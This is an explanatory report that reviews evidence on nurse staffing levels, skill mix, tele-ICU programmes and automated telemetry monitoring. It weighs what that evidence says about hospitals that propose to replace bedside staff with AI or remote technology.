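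Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022), in *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, studied 53 wards in three hospitals during 2017. On the average ward, one extra 12-hour shift by a registered nurse was associated with 9.6% lower odds that at least one patient would die there that day. This happened on 6.2% of days, so the reduction would be to about 5.6%. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Senior registered nurses appeared to have about twice the effect of junior ones. Agency nurses had no detectable effect, which the researchers take as a sign that knowing the ward and its staff matters.

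Sicker patients stay longer and so encounter more short-staffed shifts. A study that simply counts those shifts may therefore attribute harm caused by illness to short staffing. To address this, Needleman, Liu and colleagues, in *Association of registered nurse and nursing support staffing with inpatient hospital mortality*, repeated their analysis of 78,303 US patients using only the second to fifth days of each stay. They counted a shift as short when staffing fell below 75% of the unit's typical level. The estimated harm from low registered-nurse staffing rose from 3% to 5% per shift, but there were fewer short shifts to analyse, and the 5% could have been due to chance.

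The newest study of this kind, *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2026), examined 77,289 admissions to 82 wards in Japan. Before any adjustment, 3.3% of patients whose day shifts were short of nurses died, against 2.5% of the others. When the researchers matched each patient in the understaffed group with a similar one from the better-staffed group, the rates were 3.2% and 2.8%, which removed about half of the gap. This shows how much differences between patients can distort an unadjusted comparison, and matching can only deal with the differences that hospitals record.

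Morioka and colleagues found no difference in deaths for evening and night shifts. That is odd if nurses save lives by watching patients, since fewer other people are around at night. But the night comparison was a weaker test, because nursing hours in the two groups differed by only about 10% at night, compared with 19% during the day.

These designs can't control for a cause that changes from day to day, such as a doctor being ill on the same day as a nurse. They also don't show what happens after a planned, permanent cut, when staff might adapt or might get more tired each month. Even so, several teams using different methods in three countries have found more deaths when there are too few registered nurses, and hospital quality alone no longer explains this well.

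Missed vital-signs checks might be how this happens, since a nurse can't catch a falling blood pressure that nobody has measured. Griffiths reports in Nursing Times (2019) that staff in the 2018 study missed 16% of the checks due, and 44% of those due for the patients with the most worrying scores. Other analyses from the project linked low staffing to missed checks and missed checks to deaths.

### When a law changes the staffing

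When a government orders hospitals to employ more nurses, the change doesn't depend on which hospitals are already well run. This makes it a better test if researchers can compare those hospitals with others the law didn't cover.

McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared public hospitals in Queensland, Australia, where a law on nurse-to-patient ratios applied to some hospitals and not to others. They found, broadly, that deaths fell further where the law applied. Staffing is the likelier explanation for this difference, since better medicine would probably have reduced deaths in both groups. *The Effect of Nurse Staffing on Patient Outcomes in Acute Care Hospitals*, a national study from Korea, summarises the research on legislation as showing shorter stays, fewer readmissions and lower 30-day mortality. Its own data linked better staffing to shorter stays and fewer readmissions.

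California has had minimum ratios for longer. AFT's *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy* reports that deaths, and deaths after treatable complications, fell there as staffing improved. Some studies of single units found no effect on falls or pressure ulcers. AFT, a US union whose members include nurses, suggests that poor measurement and faulty research design could explain those results. That is possible, but poor measurement can also produce false positives, and a union may have an interest in blaming it only for the null results. The next test is Oregon, where a 2024 law set a limit of five patients per nurse on adult medical and surgical units, which tightened to four in June 2026.

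Laws like these add nurses, so each nurse has fewer patients. A hospital that replaces nurses with assistants removes nurses and gives their work to the assistants. The policy studies strengthen the case that registered nurses prevent deaths, but we can't use them to estimate how much of the loss an assistant would make up.

### Assistants matter too

Studies that measure each group separately don't support the conclusion that nursing assistants are useless or dangerous, though a reader might draw it from the skill-mix studies alone.

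| Study | Registered nurses | Assistants and other support staff |
|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and colleagues, 2018 | Hazard of death 3% higher per short day | 4% higher per short day, but also higher with well above the usual number |
| Needleman and colleagues, days 2 to 5 | 5% higher per short shift, possibly chance | 3% higher per short shift; 14% higher when both groups were short |
| Zaranko and colleagues | Odds of a death on the ward 9.6% lower per extra shift | No clear association |

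The 14% in the middle row suggests that registered nurses and assistants can partly cover for each other until both are short. Needleman and colleagues also ask whether registered nurses take on assistants' work when assistants are missing, and so have less time for their own.

In *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission*, Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2024) analysed 626,313 admissions to 185 units in four English trusts. Each day short of registered nurses raised the risk of death by 8%, and each day short of support staff raised it by 7%. Once the model included these understaffed days, adding the proportion of registered nurses did not improve its accuracy. This is the most important result for anyone defending a replacement plan, because it seems to contradict Aiken and colleagues, and a manager could cite it as evidence that skill mix doesn't matter.

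Griffiths and colleagues warn against reading their study as support for substitution, and their model supports that warning. Suppose a fully staffed ward swaps a registered nurse for an assistant one day. The ward is then short of registered nurses that day, which carries the 8% penalty, and the extra assistant doesn't relieve a shortage because the ward already had enough assistants. If the ward was already short of assistants, the swap trades one penalty for another of nearly the same size. The study does show that cutting assistants to protect nurses' jobs could also lead to more deaths. It can't show what happens after a permanent swap, because it compared each ward with its own average, which the swap would change.

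The 2018 study comes closer to testing a swap between registered nurses and assistants. Those wards planned for slightly more registered nurses, and slightly fewer assistants, than actually turned up. Griffiths estimates in Nursing Times that meeting the planned mix would lower mortality by about 2%, or 50 deaths a year in that hospital. The change was only 0.32 hours, or about 19 minutes, per patient per day.

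Too many assistants could do harm because registered nurses have to spend time supervising them, and may see less of the patients when someone else is washing and feeding them. Needleman points out in his editorial that nurses do much of their surveillance during these visible tasks, and that administrators who see only the tasks may think anyone could do them.

Practical nurses, who have more training than assistants, don't clearly do better. *The association between nurse staffing and hospital outcomes in injured patients* found 15% higher odds of death for each extra quarter-hour of practical nurse care per patient per day in US hospitals, and no association between nursing assistants' hours and deaths. But patients received an average of only 12 minutes of practical nurse care a day, so an extra quarter-hour would more than double it. That is a large extrapolation, and hospitals that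 rely heavily on practical nurses may differ in other ways.

Training also seems to matter among registered nurses. *The Association between Nursing Skill Mix and Patient Outcomes* describes research by Yakusheva and colleagues on 8,526 patients and the 1,477 nurses who cared for them. When nurses with bachelor's degrees gave 10% more of a patient's care, the odds of death were 11% lower. Length of stay, readmissions and costs did not differ significantly.

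### The money saved on wages

Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, used the same 626,313 English admissions to estimate the effect of bringing every understaffed day up to the ward's average staffing. They estimated that this would have cost £197 per admission and avoided 6,527 of the 31,885 deaths. That is £2,778 for each year of life in full health gained, well below the £10,000 at which Britain's health-care assessors consider a treatment exceptional value.

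Staffing was below average on 45% of patient-days, so the researchers were costing a substantial increase in staffing, not just cover for occasional bad shifts. The estimate of deaths avoided also assumes that the 8% and 7% are effects of staffing rather than associations.

The study's figures also support hiring assistants, although its conclusion favours investing in registered nurses. Filling only the registered-nurse shortages would cost £139 per admission and avoid 3,627 deaths. Filling the support-staff shortages as well would cost another £58 per admission and avoid another 2,900 deaths, at about half the cost per death avoided. For a hospital already short of assistants, hiring more of them may be the best use of additional money.

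Cutting nurses saves a hospital money on wages, but longer patient stays may offset the saving. Saville and colleagues calculate that better staffing would pay for itself once shorter stays are included, but this relies on a very large association, in which patients whose first five days were all short of registered nurses stayed 69% longer. A cautious finance director wouldn't count on the full saving. For the United States, Lasater and colleagues estimate that cutting the share of registered nurses by 10 percentage points would cost hospitals $2.9 billion because patients would stay longer. Needleman notes that a hospital paid by the day can earn more from a patient who stays longer, so the savings from good nursing may not reach the people who pay for it.

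### Applying these studies to AI

These studies show that the number and training of nurses matter for patients' survival. None of them measured whether nurses catch an AI's mistakes, and few describe any automation on the wards. The 2018 English study is a partial exception, because staff there recorded vital signs in an electronic system called Vitalpac. The system could store a measurement only after somebody had taken it, and staff still missed 44% of the checks on the patients who most needed them.

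The findings apply to a hospital that wants to replace staff because of AI only if the departing staff do similar work to the nurses in the studies. The 12 nurses at Montefiore reviewed charts for insurers and did not look after patients on a ward, so the mortality studies have almost no bearing on their jobs. The telemetry technicians leaving Springfield aren't registered nurses. If a hospital counts technicians as nursing staff, cutting them raises its share of registered nurses, and the results from Aiken and colleagues could be misread as predicting fewer deaths. The results on support staff are a better guide, and they suggest that when helpers leave, the remaining nurses may have less time to watch their patients.

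The effect of cutting staff also depends on which part of the work the technology takes over. If missed vital signs cause many of the deaths, a sensor that monitors patients continuously and gets someone to the bedside reliably might prevent some of them, even with fewer staff. The staffing studies didn't test this, so they can't rule it out. A tool that writes discharge notes may give nurses more time with patients, but the hospital loses that benefit if it uses the time saved to justify employing fewer nurses.

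Catching an AI's error may take different skills from noticing that a patient is getting worse. A nurse's training helps her recognise an infection, but it may not help her spot a plausible false sentence in a chart summary, particularly if she trusts the summaries. Knowing the patient probably helps with both. A hospital can't get the catch rate for AI errors from a mortality study, so it has to measure that rate separately.

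The studies can still give a rough estimate of how many more patients might die if a hospital replaced bedside registered nurses. At the average European death rate, a hospital with 5,000 surgical patients a year would have 64 deaths. If it lowered its share of registered nurses by 10 percentage points, the European estimate implies about eight more deaths a year, with a range of one to 16 from chance alone. If confounding accounts for half the association, the figure is about four. To leave patients no worse off, the AI would have to prevent that many deaths beyond those the present staff could prevent with the same tool. The managers proposing the change should have to explain how it would do so.

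## Read the tele-ICU studies for whether experts were added or removed

In a *tele-ICU*, remote specialists use video and data links to monitor intensive care patients or advise the team at the bedside. They are usually intensivists, physicians who specialise in intensive care. Research on tele-ICUs shows what happens when a hospital uses technology to bring in expertise from elsewhere, and managers may cite it when they propose to keep fewer experts on site. But because the remote experts are people, the research can't show how well software catches errors.

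Semuels (2026) reports in *Inside the Troubling Rise of TeleICUs* that more US hospitals are using remote critical-care doctors as they struggle with costs, and that experts say patient care can suffer. But in most of the published research, a remote specialist joins a bedside team that stays in place. Even Philips, which supplied nearly all the hospitals in the largest US study, says remote critical care "doesn't replace bedside care".

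### Who watches, and who can act

In the most elaborate tele-ICUs, nurses and intensivists in a remote centre monitor several units continuously. They receive live vital signs from the bedside monitors, and software alerts them when a patient's readings get worse. One of them then checks the record, looks at the patient through a camera in the room and talks to the bedside nurse. At UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts, the remote team also checked how bedside staff responded to alarms, and intervened if the response was slow and the patient unstable, according to UMass Medical School's *Remote electronic monitoring helps critically ill patients*. A team like this can catch errors that the bedside staff miss.

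Other hospitals schedule rounds in which a remote intensivist joins by video, usually once a day, and discusses each patient with the local staff. For the rest of the day, patients depend on whoever is in the unit. The cheapest arrangement is a specialist on call at home, whom the bedside staff contact when they want help. That specialist can catch errors only in cases that the bedside staff have already recognised as difficult.

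Remote specialists also differ in whether they can give orders or only advice. *Telemedicine in adult intensive care* (Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies. In 12, the remote staff both advised and made treatment decisions, in seven they only advised, and in one they only made decisions. Four studies didn't report what the remote staff could do, a serious omission for anyone judging whether a remote doctor can stand in for one on site.

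### Comparing units before and after

Of the 26 studies in the review, 18 compared death rates before and after a hospital introduced remote monitoring. This design is weak because other things change in the meantime, including how ill the patients are.

Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Association of telemedicine for remote monitoring of intensive care patients with mortality*, studied six ICUs in five US hospitals. In-hospital mortality was 12.0% among 2,034 patients before remote monitoring and 9.9% among 2,108 patients afterwards, a difference of 21 deaths per 1,000 patients. After adjustment for severity of illness, the risk of death was 15% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 29% lower to 3% higher, so the overall benefit was not statistically significant. Sicker patients seemed to benefit, while less sick patients did no better or did worse.

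In that study, local doctors gave the remote team full authority over treatment for only 31% of patients. For the rest, the team could intervene only when a patient's life was in danger.

The results from UMass Memorial were much better. Lilly and colleagues followed 6,290 patients in seven ICUs between 2005 and 2007. Deaths in the ICU fell from 10.7% to 8.6%, and the average ICU stay fell from 6.4 days to 4.5. The remote team could write orders. The ICUs already had dedicated intensivists and strong programmes for following best practice, so the remote team added expertise to units that had more of it than most hospitals.

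The size of the benefit depends heavily on statistical adjustment. The raw death rates imply that the odds of dying in the ICU fell by about a fifth, whereas Pscheidl and colleagues list an adjusted drop of 63%. An adjustment that large may be right if the later patients were much sicker, but then the result relies on how well the researchers measured severity of illness.

Lilly later led a larger study of 118,990 patients in 56 ICUs at 32 hospitals. *A multicenter study of ICU telemedicine reengineering of adult critical care* (Lilly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2014) found that, after adjustment, the tele-ICU group's death rate was 26% lower than the comparison group's in the ICU and 16% lower in hospital. Two of the practices associated with better results were an intensivist reviewing the case within an hour of admission and a quicker response to alerts. Both would help a team catch errors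 early. But hospitals that managed these things may have been better organised in other ways, and no one assigned the programmes at random.

Nassar, Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues studied ICUs at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former US service members. *Impact of an intensive care unit telemedicine program on patient outcomes* compares eight ICUs that introduced remote monitoring in 2011 and 2012 with others that did not.

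| Deaths within 30 days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ICUs that introduced remote monitoring | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| ICUs that did not | 12.0% | 10.2% |

Deaths fell in the units that had changed nothing. That fall could be due to chance, but if one of those units had bought a new system that year, a before-and-after study might have attributed the fall to the system.

Nassar and colleagues found no evidence that remote monitoring reduced deaths or shortened stays, but this doesn't establish that it had no effect. Fewer than 3% of patients in the monitored ICUs died there even before monitoring began, so there were few deaths to prevent, and the review's figures for ICU deaths are compatible with odds anywhere from 40% lower to 91% higher. A later analysis that Philips promotes linked longer use of remote critical care in Veterans Affairs hospitals to lower mortality. The reductions were significant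 only after five years, a period in which much else can change in a hospital.

*Hospital length of stay falls after tele-ICU implementation in safety-net hospitals* (Hornick, 2026) reports a newer before-and-after comparison, in which patients at four US hospitals stayed 1.7 days less in the 18 months after a tele-ICU began. The founder of a tele-ICU company presented the figures, so they need some allowance for her interest in the result as well as the same scrutiny as the earlier ones.

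### Gains at a minority of hospitals

In the largest of these studies, Kahn and colleagues (2016) used US Medicare records to compare 132 hospitals that adopted continuous remote monitoring with 389 similar hospitals that didn't. They measured deaths within 90 days of admission in the two years before adoption and the two years after. They then subtracted the change at the comparison hospitals from the change at the adopters, which removes any trend that affected both groups equally.

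Tele-ICU adoption was associated with 4% lower odds of death. Since about 24% of patients died, that is roughly seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The gain is worthwhile if it is real, though much smaller than the one at UMass Memorial.

Results varied widely around the average. Deaths fell significantly at 16 of the 132 hospitals, rose significantly at nine, and did not change significantly at the rest. If remote monitoring had no effect anywhere, chance would produce about three significant falls and three significant rises, so it probably helped at some hospitals and may have done harm at a few. The hospitals that improved tended to be large and urban. In rural hospitals, which usually buy a tele-ICU because they are short of specialists, the estimated odds of death were 6% higher, although chance could explain that.

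Kahn and colleagues suggest several reasons why deaths might rise. One is that when two teams are responsible for watching the same patient, each may leave it to the other. The same can happen when nurses double-check each other's drug doses.

The 2025 review lists this study as favouring usual care, with a 4% *higher* risk of death under telemedicine. The patient total it gives, 292,636, covers only the hospitals that adopted telemedicine, so the review seems to have used the change over time at those hospitals without subtracting the change at the others. Adjusted mortality rose slightly in both groups, but less at the hospitals that adopted telemedicine. The comparison with similar hospitals was the study's main strength, so its own estimate is better to use.

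### Randomised trials

Researchers have also randomly assigned whole ICUs to telemedicine, which deals with most of the differences between hospitals. The biggest such trial is TELESCOPE, which ran in 30 ICUs in Brazilian public hospitals from June 2019 to July 2021. Half the units continued as usual. The others had video rounds from Monday to Friday, led by a remote intensivist with a nurse and a respiratory therapist. According to a summary from ISGlobal, one of the institutes that ran the trial, the rounds came "in addition to the usual care" (*Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model*, 2024).

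Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises intensive care trials, gives the results for the 15,230 patients in the main part of the trial:

| | Remote rounds | Usual care | Adjusted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ICU stay | 8.1 days | 7.1 days | 8% longer (from 5% shorter to 24% longer) |
| Deaths in hospital | 41.6% | 40.2% | 1.2 points lower (from 4.2 lower to 1.9 higher) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The trial's organisers had hoped to shorten stays by a day and a half.

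The remote doctors' rounds took place on 68% of the days they should have. They produced 151,723 recommendations, and the local staff accepted 74% of them, or between three and four per patient at each visit. Patients still did not measurably benefit. Many of the recommendations may have been minor. Adriano Pereira, who co-led the trial, told ISGlobal that some of the ICUs may not have had enough staff or resources to benefit. Nearly three-quarters of the patients also arrived after the Covid-19 pandemic had begun, when an extra staff member at the bedside might have helped more than a remote doctor's advice.

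In contrast, *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes*, an observational study from Brazil, found that Covid-19 patients discussed at remote rounds on a larger share of their ICU days were less likely to die in the ICU. The randomised result deserves more weight, because a patient who dies on the first night can't be discussed at any round, so some of the association in the Brazilian study could arise even if the rounds had no effect.

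Germany's ERIC trial used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every unit starts with usual care and switches to the new arrangement on a randomly chosen date. *Enhanced Recovery after Intensive Care* describes daily video rounds by experienced intensivists at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The rounds focused on whether local staff were meeting eight standards of good intensive care. Three months before the rounds began, the staff took a course on those standards and the video equipment. Dos Santos, Chaves and colleagues (2026) summarise the outcome in *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*: the local teams met the standards more often, but patients' outcomes did not directly improve. Among 1,462 patients, the risk of dying within 180 days was 2% higher with telemedicine, with a range from 24% lower to 36% higher.

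ERIC may have helped some patients come off ventilators sooner. *The impact of an intensive care telemedicine program on weaning*, a later analysis, found that staff tested more often whether patients could breathe unaided, and that patients who came off the ventilator had spent less time on it. The proportion who came off successfully did not change. According to the review, ventilation also lasted longer in the telemedicine group as a whole, perhaps because sicker patients were recruited into it. The shorter times among patients who came off are therefore weak evidence of a benefit.

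A second German trial, by Marx and colleagues (2022), shows how much that kind of recruitment can distort a result. Patients in its telemedicine group were more than twice as likely to die in the ICU. After adjustment for age, hospital and severity of illness, their odds of dying were 28% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Pscheidl and colleagues considered all 26 studies, with about 2.2 million patients, but did not combine them into one estimate. The hospitals, the remote teams' powers and the methods differed too much for an average to describe any real programme. They rated the evidence on deaths as very uncertain. They also found that no study had measured how often telemedicine led staff to detect a disease correctly. Readers therefore have to use deaths and lengths of stay to infer whether remote experts catch more errors, as they do with the nurse-staffing studies.

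The next large result should come from TELESCOPE 2. *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices* (Pereira, Barbeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which adds remote nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists to the intensivist's rounds in 25 Brazilian ICUs, and also adds regular safety meetings. Data collection was due to end in January 2026. The researchers published their analysis plan in October, and no results had appeared by early December. Participating ICUs had to have doctors and nurses on site 24 hours a day, and on-site staff validate every remote recommendation, so any benefit the trial finds will come from adding experts.

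### Does authority explain the results?

Deaths fell at UMass Memorial, where the remote team could write orders, but not in TELESCOPE, where it could only advise. Kalvelage and colleagues concluded in a 2021 meta-analysis that remote teams reduce deaths when they have authority to make decisions. Two of them, Benstoem and Dohmen, later worked on the 2025 review, which points out that the earlier analysis had mixed adjusted and unadjusted results from non-randomised studies.

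The idea is plausible, but these two programmes also differed in country, hours of cover and the staff already on site. Since the Brazilian teams accepted three-quarters of the advice, authority to give orders would have affected only the remaining quarter. It might have mattered more for speed, because a doctor watching at 3 a.m. who can order a drug doesn't have to find someone who agrees.

A remote doctor who spots a problem can tell the intensivist in the unit, but if that intensivist is gone, the remote doctor needs the authority to give orders and someone on site who can carry them out.

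A wrongful-death lawsuit in Connecticut alleges this kind of failure. A man died in the ICU at Bridgeport Hospital's Milford campus, which used remote doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Yale New Haven Health hospital's tele-ICU model highlighted in wrongful death lawsuit* reports that, according to the complaint, the attending physician did not see him for several hours, an off-site physician had to order the breathing tube he needed, and the doctor on site did not know how to find the ICU. News 12 reports that the family also says no doctor on site assessed him until after he had shown seizure-like behaviour. Yale New Haven Health, which operates the hospital, says it is committed to safe care and can't comment on a pending case.

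These are one side's claims about one death, and they don't show how common such failures are. If they are accurate, the remote doctor recognised what the patient needed, but providing it still required a capable doctor in the room.

### Sorting the studies by who was at the bedside

For a staffing decision, how on-site staffing changed matters more than whether a study's result was good or bad. Only one of the studies below clearly involved withdrawing specialists. In *The Case for Telemedicine-Enhanced Nighttime Staffing in a Neuro-ICU*, Udeh, Thompson and colleagues (2025) studied a Cleveland Clinic unit that gave up its overnight specialists.

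| Study | Staff at the bedside | Remote experts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Local doctors kept control of most treatment | Monitored continuously, with full authority for 31% of patients | No significant change after adjustment |
| UMass Medical School | Dedicated intensivists already in place | Monitored continuously and could write orders | Fell |
| Nassar and colleagues | No withdrawal reported | Monitored patients remotely | No significant change |
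| Kahn and colleagues | Not recorded | Monitored continuously | Fell slightly overall, significantly at 16 of 132 hospitals |
| TELESCOPE | Doctors and nurses stayed | Gave advice on weekday rounds | No significant difference |
| ERIC | Local teams, with extra training | Held daily rounds | No significant difference |
| Udeh and colleagues | Specialists fell from nine to five | On call at night by phone or video | Fell in the ICU |

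Some of the entries are less certain than they look. Pscheidl and colleagues say most studies described usual care poorly or not at all, and Medicare bills don't record who was on the ward. Some of the hospitals in Kahn's study could have cut bedside staff when they adopted tele-ICU. If they did, nobody knows whether those were the hospitals where deaths rose.

### Why results from addition don't transfer to removal

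There are four possible arrangements, because a unit can have a bedside specialist or not, and a remote specialist or not. Here are invented numbers of deaths per 1,000 patients for each:

| | No remote specialist | Remote specialist |
|---|---|---|
| **Bedside specialist** | 100 | 95 |
| **No bedside specialist** | 130 | 120 |

Adding a remote specialist saves five lives in a unit that has a bedside specialist and ten in a unit that doesn't. Two well-run trials could find those benefits, and both would be right. But a hospital that *replaces* its bedside specialist with a remote one goes from 100 deaths to 120. The calculation is:

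**extra deaths from replacement = deaths from losing the bedside specialist − deaths the remote specialist prevents when working without one**

In this example that is 30 − 10 = 20. The study at UMass Memorial compared the two arrangements in the top row, because its ICUs kept their intensivists. The benefit it measured isn't in the formula, so even a very large one wouldn't be evidence about replacement.

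TELESCOPE is closer to the bottom row. Its ICUs had doctors, but the trial excluded units where an on-site intensivist already led structured daily rounds. It estimated something like the last term in the formula and found no clear reduction in deaths. Under the formula, if a remote specialist prevents few deaths in a unit without a bedside specialist, adding one does little to make up for losing the bedside specialist. The result therefore suggests that it does matter whether the expert is remote or on site.

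"No significant difference" is also a weaker finding than "no difference". TELESCOPE's results are compatible with anything from 42 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 19 more. To show that a cheaper arrangement is safe, researchers normally run a *non-inferiority* trial. They decide in advance how much extra harm would be too much, and the arrangement passes only if the results rule out that much. If a hospital would not accept ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients, a result that allows for 19 fails the test. None of the three trials in the review was designed to show that a unit could safely do without its bedside specialists.

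In the formula, replacement can still be harmless if removing the bedside specialist leads to few extra deaths, perhaps because she was on duty at hours when she added little. The Cleveland Clinic's experiment may have been an example.

### A neuro-ICU that gave up its night specialists

The unit has 24 beds for patients with severe brain and spinal conditions, in a 1,200-bed teaching hospital. Until June 2017, a neurointensivist (an intensivist who specialises in such patients) was in the building day and night. From July, one was there for 12 hours during the day. At night, advanced practice nurses, who have graduate training and can diagnose and prescribe, ran the unit with trainee doctors. They could phone a neurointensivist at home or start a video link from a mobile cart.

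| | July 2016 to June 2017 | July 2017 to June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurointensivists | 9 | 5 |
| Advanced practice nurses | 8 | 10 |
| Patients | 1,542 | 1,531 |
| Deaths in the ICU | 150 (9.7%) | 96 (6.3%) |
| Median ICU stay | 2.1 days | 2.2 days |
| Median hospital stay | 7.0 days | 7.5 days |

After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of dying in the ICU were 41% lower in the second year (range 18% to 57%). Survivors spent 10% longer in the ICU and 13% longer in hospital.

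This is better evidence for substitution than the studies of addition provide, because the hospital removed nearly half its specialists and the researchers looked at every patient admitted over two years. The figures are evidence against the view that fewer experts on site must mean more deaths.

But it's hard to believe that removing four specialists prevented more than a third of the deaths, and Udeh and colleagues don't claim it did. They say other factors, such as continuing efforts to improve care, probably contributed. A change in the kinds of patients explains little of the drop. If patients in each diagnostic group had died at the first year's rate, there would have been 145 deaths in the second year instead of 96.

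Whatever caused most of the fall in deaths could also have hidden some harm from the switch. Suppose better overall care would have brought deaths down to 5% with all nine specialists still there. The actual rate of 6.3% would then mean that the new arrangement caused 13 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. A comparison unit that kept its night specialists would have helped to settle this, but the study had none. The researchers conclude that the switch did not worsen mortality, but they observed only that mortality did not get worse after it.

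The study counted only deaths in the ICU. Udeh and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that ICUs without a doctor at night may have lower mortality because they handle end-of-life decisions differently. If staff wait until morning to discuss stopping treatment, some patients may be moved and die elsewhere. The paper doesn't report hospital-wide deaths, so we can't tell how often this happened.

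The longer stays also have several possible explanations, such as night staff putting off transfers until a specialist arrived or fewer beds being free on the wards. The average stay rose from about ten days to eleven, which for some 1,400 survivors a year would fill about four more hospital beds. The hospital would have to set that cost against four specialists' salaries, less the pay of two more nurses. The researchers could not work out the true difference in cost.

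It would also be wrong to credit the technology, because staff used the video cart only about 10.5 times a month, or roughly once every three nights, in a unit that admitted nearly 130 patients a month. They still reached specialists mainly by phone. Nobody counted the calls, or the nights when the specialist had to come in. If there were many of either, the neurointensivists were still doing much of the night work, from home. If there were few, the nurses and trainees either managed well alone or failed to recognise some cases where they needed help. A count of errors would distinguish these possibilities, but the study didn't include one.

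The hospital also kept much of its expertise. The same kind of specialist still led the unit by day and could correct overnight problems in the morning. The night staff on site were highly trained, and they called neurointensivists rather than general doctors or software. Earlier studies cited by Udeh and colleagues had found no clear advantage in having an intensivist present at night when daytime staffing was already strong. The Clinic therefore removed its specialists from the hours when earlier research suggested their absence would matter least.

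A similar unit could reasonably use this result to justify a careful trial of its own night staffing. The result does not support removing the daytime specialist or replacing advanced practice nurses with less-trained staff. The hospital at Springfield is a different case, because its telemetry technicians do the continuous watching. At the Cleveland Clinic, the people who watched patients at night stayed, and there were more of them.

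## Judge what remote and automated patient monitoring can take over

A remote specialist still watches the patient, but with heart monitors, wearable sensors and risk scores, software does some of the watching. Springfield is one hospital that treats better monitoring as a reason to do without the technician at the screen. What a hospital loses by doing so depends on which of the technician's tasks the software does.

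*What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) discusses the death of a 78-year-old woman whose heart rhythm a technician was watching from another part of the hospital. He saw her heart slowing and phoned the ward, but her nurse was with another patient, and the woman's heart stopped while he was on hold. He called back, nobody answered, and he wondered whether staff were already treating her or the signal was false. By then her nurse had gone in to take the morning vital signs and found her without a pulse. A more sensitive detector would have made no difference, because the technician had already seen the problem.

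### The parts of the job

| Part | Who does it now | What automation can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: getting a usable signal | Nurses and assistants attach electrodes and take vital signs | Taking and recording readings, but not reattaching a loose electrode |
| Detecting: noticing a change | Monitor software, backed by technicians or nurses | Most of it |
| Filtering: discarding false or trivial alarms | Technicians where a hospital has them, otherwise nurses | Some of it, by combining several signals |
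| Interpreting: working out what the change means for this patient | Nurses and doctors, at the bedside or remotely | Part of it, using what is in the record |
| Reaching someone | Technicians, by phone | Sending the message and passing it on if nobody replies |
| Acting | Nurses, doctors and emergency teams | Very little |

Monitors have detected abnormal rhythms and sounded alarms automatically for decades. So a plan to replace technicians with software is mostly about who will dismiss the false alarms and how the real ones will reach someone who is free to respond.

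The top row causes more work than people expect. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* notes that around 42% of the notifications from a central monitoring unit at Cleveland Clinic came from problems such as failed leads and lost signals. When an electrode comes off, the patient goes unmonitored until someone reattaches it, even if the system sends a text message about it.

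A large time saving at one step can also lead to a smaller one in the patient's care. *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System* compares 249 patients on a general ward with and without wireless equipment. With the equipment, readings reached the record in about 4 minutes instead of 45. Staff called the rapid response team, the emergency staff who come when a patient is getting worse, about 28 minutes after a reading instead of 42. That gain of about 14 minutes is useful, but it is only about a third of the time saved on recording.

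### What technicians keep away from nurses

The best count of a telemetry technician's work comes from a 545-bed teaching hospital in Baltimore. *Telemetry Monitor Watchers Reduce Bedside Nurses’ Exposure to Alarms* (Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examined every alert from the hospital's monitors outside intensive care over two months. Two medical assistants with extra training watched up to 96 patients between them. They had between 15 and 60 seconds to dismiss an alert, depending on how serious it looked. If they didn't, the system texted the patient's nurse, then the nurse in charge of the unit, and finally the nurse in charge of the monitoring station.

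The system raised 20,775 alerts, about one every four minutes, and the watchers dismissed 87% of them. As a result, a nurse with five monitored patients received fewer than two alerts in a 12-hour shift, instead of the 13 or so she would have received if they had all gone straight to her.

Much of this work was error-catching, but the technicians were mostly catching the monitors' false alarms rather than emergencies the monitors had missed. Critics of staff cuts seldom mention this kind of error-catching. The monitors reported 6,954 rhythms that would kill a patient if they were real, and the technicians rejected 5,170 of them, probably because a patient had moved or a wire had come loose. None of the 6,954 led to a call for the resuscitation team. If the technicians leave, the immediate result is that phone alerts interrupt nurses more often. Any harm to patients comes later, because the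 interruptions disrupt other care or because nurses stop trusting the alarms and miss a real one.

We can't tell from the study how often the watchers were wrong, because Palchaudhuri and colleagues counted an alert as unimportant if a watcher had dismissed it, and nobody checked those decisions independently. It is reassuring that the two monitored patients who needed the resuscitation team had low oxygen, not a rhythm the watchers had dismissed. But that comparison wouldn't reveal a missed rhythm that did less damage.

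The watchers cost about $800 a day, or a little under $3 for each alert they stopped. That would pay for roughly four or five minutes of a registered nurse's time. Palchaudhuri and colleagues think watchers are worth the money at most hospitals. They are probably right where a nurse has to walk to a central screen to look at a rhythm. But if she can see it on her phone and dismiss it in ten seconds, the wage savings are less clear, and the case for watchers depends on how the interruption affects her other work.

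Nurses don't treat all alarms alike, which limits the damage. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). Less than 1% of bedside alarms needed any action, and the average response took over ten minutes. The average for a lethal rhythm was 1.2 minutes, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Nurses also responded faster to children whose earlier alarms had been real. The number of pointless alarms in the previous two hours didn't affect response time, which is evidence against the simplest account of *alarm fatigue*, that staff stop responding because they have just heard too many false alarms.

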